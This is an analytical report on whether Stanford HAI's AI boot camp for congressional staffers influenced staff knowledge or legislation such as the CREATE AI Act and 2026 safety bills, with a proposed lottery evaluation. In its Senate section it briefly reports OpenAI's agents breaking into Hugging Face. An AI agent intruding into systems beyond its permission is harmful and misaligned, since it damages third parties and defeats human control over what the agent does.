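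### Compared with an industry trip

The Stanford course looks fairly independent compared with an industry-organised trip to Austin, Texas. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, an article for the news site Sludge, that the ITI Institute, a technology-industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides there. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. The aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Shaw's article is about the Austin trip, so it is not evidence that Stanford lobbied anyone.

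Google and Nvidia were on both programmes in 2026, but meeting companies was the purpose of the Austin trip and only about a tenth of the Stanford schedule. The ethics rules reflect this difference poorly because they mostly concern who sponsors a trip and who travels with the staffers, not whom the staffers meet. Universities can tick "Not Applicable" where most other sponsors must promise that no registered lobbyist will accompany House staff on any part of the journey.

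Congressional aides who handle AI can hear from technology companies without leaving Washington. They have fewer chances to spend an hour with a professor of health law or a privacy researcher, and scholars like these speak at most of the Stanford sessions.

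## Is there evidence that it changed what staffers understood or what Congress did?

There is very little evidence of either. HAI does not appear to have published any survey or test comparing what staffers knew before and after the course, and no outside researcher seems to have run one. The available evidence is a testimonial, a figure on applications, some remarks about former attendees' careers, and the fact that some offices that sent staff have also worked on AI bills.

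| Claim | Evidence for it | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Staffers understood AI better afterwards | One attendee's testimonial from 2023 | Weak, though the claim is plausible |
| Rising demand shows that the course works | Applications rose 40% in 2023 | Shows interest, not learning |
| The course helped people into senior jobs | A few unnamed former attendees | None |
| The course led to the CREATE AI Act | One sponsor's aide attended a year earlier | Very weak |
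| The course led to the Senate's 2026 safety talks | One negotiator's aide was on the list | None, and press reports give another cause |
| The 2026 course led to Jay Obernolte's AI bills | Obernolte's aide was on the list | The dates rule it out |

### Praise, applications and promotions

Agbeko Petty, a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee who attended in 2023, told Stanford HAI, "I left with a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks," and said every staffer should go. HAI chose whom to quote, and it ran the quotation in an article that invited readers to apply. Petty gave no example of a belief that had changed. Petty probably did learn something from 13 sessions with specialists, but it is harder to know how much staffers learn and whether they remember it when they later work on a bill.

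The 40% rise in applications is even weaker evidence of learning, because people apply before they take the course. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 courses. Daniel Zhang of HAI attributed the extra interest to AI's move "from fringe technology to mainstream", which would explain the rise even if the course were bad.

HAI's claims about careers are hard to check because it didn't name the attendees. It reported that one had joined President Biden's cabinet and that others had leadership positions at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for AI. But HAI picks mid- to senior-level staff, and many such people move into the executive branch when their party wins the White House, as the Democrats did in 2020. These jobs are therefore weak evidence that the boot camps helped, even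 though only 48 people had attended before 2023, including those in the 2019 course. Katherine Tai, who is presumably the cabinet member, was already a senior trade lawyer in the House before her promotion, and a three-day course on topics such as ransomware and machine learning probably had little to do with it.

### The research resource and the CREATE AI Act

HAI has a better claim to have influenced Congress on NAIRR, the proposed pool of computing power and data for academics, but most of its work on NAIRR was unrelated to the boot camp.

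By 2020, Li and Etchemendy, then HAI's directors, were calling for a national research cloud. Congress then commissioned a plan for one through the National AI Initiative Act, which became law at the start of 2021. Li sat on the task force that wrote the plan, and Wald co-wrote a report and a law journal article on the idea. The task force released its recommendations in January 2023, according to the press article *‘It’s got everyone’s attention'*.

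The CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law, followed on 28 July 2023. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored it in each chamber: Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte in the House, and Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds in the Senate.

At least one sponsor's office had sent someone to the course by then. Obernolte's legislative director appears in Stanford HAI's 2022 booklet, a year before the bill. The course could therefore have influenced the bill, but little else suggests that it did. Congress had already asked for the plan before the first AI-only course. Obernolte also has a master's degree in AI, so he had little need for an aide to explain why researchers need computing power.

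The other known visits came too late to have prompted the bill. The 2023 cohort reached Stanford ten days after the sponsors introduced it. Eshoo's office sent a health adviser in 2024, and Rounds's AI adviser was on the list for 2026. The course might still have won the bill some later supporters. Congress publishes the date each member cosponsors a bill, so a researcher could check whether members tended to sign on soon after their aides returned. Such a pattern would be only suggestive, because an office that likes research funding may be more likely both to apply to Stanford and to support the bill.

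Committees in both chambers approved the CREATE AI Act in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. HAI's years of direct advocacy therefore contributed to a task force and a plan, and probably to the pilot version that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. They apparently did not lead to a law, and a three-day course is unlikely to have achieved more.

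### The Senate safety bill of 2026

A month after the 2026 course, three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill: Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican leader. Cruz's national security adviser, Brandon Gindt, was on the list for the course. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one idea under discussion, which was to let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

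*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. People who knew about the talks told Gold that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) repeats that account, but it summarises Gold's article, so the two are a single report from anonymous sources.

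Congress faced plenty of other pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass safety legislation, according to LaCasse. A week later, a coalition that included consumer groups and AI safety organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers as reasons for binding standards.

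It is also unlikely that the course influenced the bill through Gindt, whose background is in defence intelligence. The Commerce Committee's own staff would normally handle a bill like this, and none of them were on the Stanford list. Nor were any aides to Klobuchar or Thune. The course had also never advertised a session on loss of control, the danger Coxon warned about. Gindt could still have had some effect, for example by making a useful remark in a meeting that nobody would have mentioned to a reporter.

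In any case, the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Democrats then won the Senate, so Cruz will lose the committee chair in January. In a letter on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and suggested a select committee on the subject. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress. The three negotiators do not appear to have introduced a bill, so there is not yet any legislation that the course could have influenced.

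### Offices that were already writing AI bills

Will Burns, an aide to Obernolte, is an AI policy specialist who drafts national legislation. That work came before the course, though someone could easily credit the course with it. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a national AI law on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

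A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July, before the Stanford course began on 10 August. It would require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Burns's biography in Stanford HAI's booklet already mentioned bills on regulating models and overriding state laws.

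If offices that sent staff to Stanford turned out to have introduced twice as many AI bills as other offices, the difference could be a selection effect, because offices that already care about AI are more likely to apply. Measuring the course's effect requires knowing what the same offices would have done without it.

Even when a member of Congress acted after the course, the course may not have been the reason. Representative Sara Jacobs had an aide on the 2026 list who leads the office's AI work, and by October Jacobs and Beyer had floated a new AI bill. The timing is more promising than in the Burns case, but according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, the bill combined parts of two bills from June and July, before the course. One was on reporting AI incidents and the other on keeping the ability to shut models down. Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI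 about the Hugging Face attack also came a month after Hawley's policy counsel was due at Stanford, but the counsel's biography already listed an interest in AI control, and the attack was reason enough to write.

### What experiments with lawmakers have found

Political scientists can avoid selection bias by randomly choosing who receives information. Adam Zelizer did this in a state legislature for *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), using briefings on particular bills. Members who were briefed on a bill were more likely to cosponsor it. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that legislators also took cues from their colleagues, so a briefing can affect people who never heard it.

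Other experiments had similar results. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters on a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members voted more in line with their constituents than the rest did. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. Their towns were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters than the towns of mayors who weren't told.

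These results make it more believable that the boot camp has some effect, but they don't apply to it very well. Each experiment gave elected officials information about one decision and then looked at that decision. HAI teaches aides, who must still persuade a member, and it covers topics from hospital software to power stations without recommending a bill. State legislators also tend to have far fewer staff than members of Congress, so they have more need of a briefing. But nearly 24 hours of teaching is much more than a briefing, and Zelizer's second finding suggests that aides might pass some of it on. The experiments suggest that the boot camp is more likely to lead to small, specific changes, such as a better definition in a bill on chip exports, than to new laws.

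### Where else staffers learn about AI

Staffers can also learn about AI elsewhere, so the course can't be credited with everything its graduates know. Fellowships are probably the most serious alternative. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists the organisation placed in congressional offices in 2026. Four of the host offices were also on that year's Stanford list: those of Senators Rounds and Brian Schatz, the House Appropriations Committee, and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. If Schatz's office writes a good AI bill next year, the credit could belong to the fellow who worked there on AI governance, the aide who spent three days at Stanford, or neither.

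Johns Hopkins and Princeton also teach staffers, and Princeton's 2024 sessions included people from federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Law. Three of the four members of the Senate AI Working Group sponsored the CREATE AI Act, and the group encouraged committees to keep seeking advice from outside experts.

AI expertise is still scarce in Congress. Irwin found no aide on a House member's personal staff who worked only on AI, and reported that technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, who brief members' aides. Teaching a committee aide may therefore do more good than teaching a member's aide, which makes the fall in committee staff on the Stanford lists a little worrying. But an aide who covers six other subjects and has no specialist to ask may gain the most from a general course.

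Congress set up its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1974 and closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it and points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. Those lobbyists are in Washington all year and also compete for staffers' attention through industry-funded trips, while Stanford teaches about 25 staffers a year.

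### How HAI could find out

HAI could measure immediate learning at almost no cost by giving staffers a short test on Monday morning and a similar one on Wednesday afternoon. Few people would learn much about AI in those three days without the course, so most of any improvement would come from the teaching, though some could come from familiarity with the test. But a Wednesday test can't measure what staffers remember six months later or whether they do anything differently. By then, staffers who didn't attend would have learned about AI too, making the course's effect harder to isolate.

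To measure how much the boot camp changed what staffers understood, HAI would need a comparison group, which it could create by admitting applicants by lottery. It would first remove unqualified applicants, then draw names at random from the rest. It could hold separate draws for each party and chamber to keep the mix it wants. Six months later, everyone in the draw, whether selected or not, would take the same test, perhaps including a short memo on a draft bill, marked by people who didn't know who had attended.

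The main difficulty is the small number of places. Suppose HAI admitted 28 people and turned away 100. These figures are illustrative, because HAI has not published its number of applicants, though *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers* refers loosely to "hundreds" in 2023. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference that the test could reliably pick up would be

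(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/28 + 1/100) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations.

For a single year's lottery to reliably detect a benefit, the average attendee would have to score better than about 73% of those turned away. That is a large effect for a short course after six months, so one year's lottery could easily miss a worthwhile benefit. Pooling five years, with 140 people admitted and 500 turned away, would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.27 standard deviations, or scoring better than about 61%. Testing people when they apply would also help. If those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the smallest detectable difference would fall to roughly 0.43 standard deviations for one year and 0.19 for five.

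Effects on legislation would be harder to detect. If 20% of the staffers turned away worked for a member who cosponsored an AI bill in the following year, even the five-year lottery would reliably detect a rise only if the share among attendees was at least about 31%. Colleagues who share notes would blur the comparison, as would offices with several applicants. The staffers turned away would also have little reason to take the test, and if only the keenest agreed, selection bias would return. To encourage more of them to take it, HAI could offer them a place in the next year's draw, or a one-day version of the course after the test.
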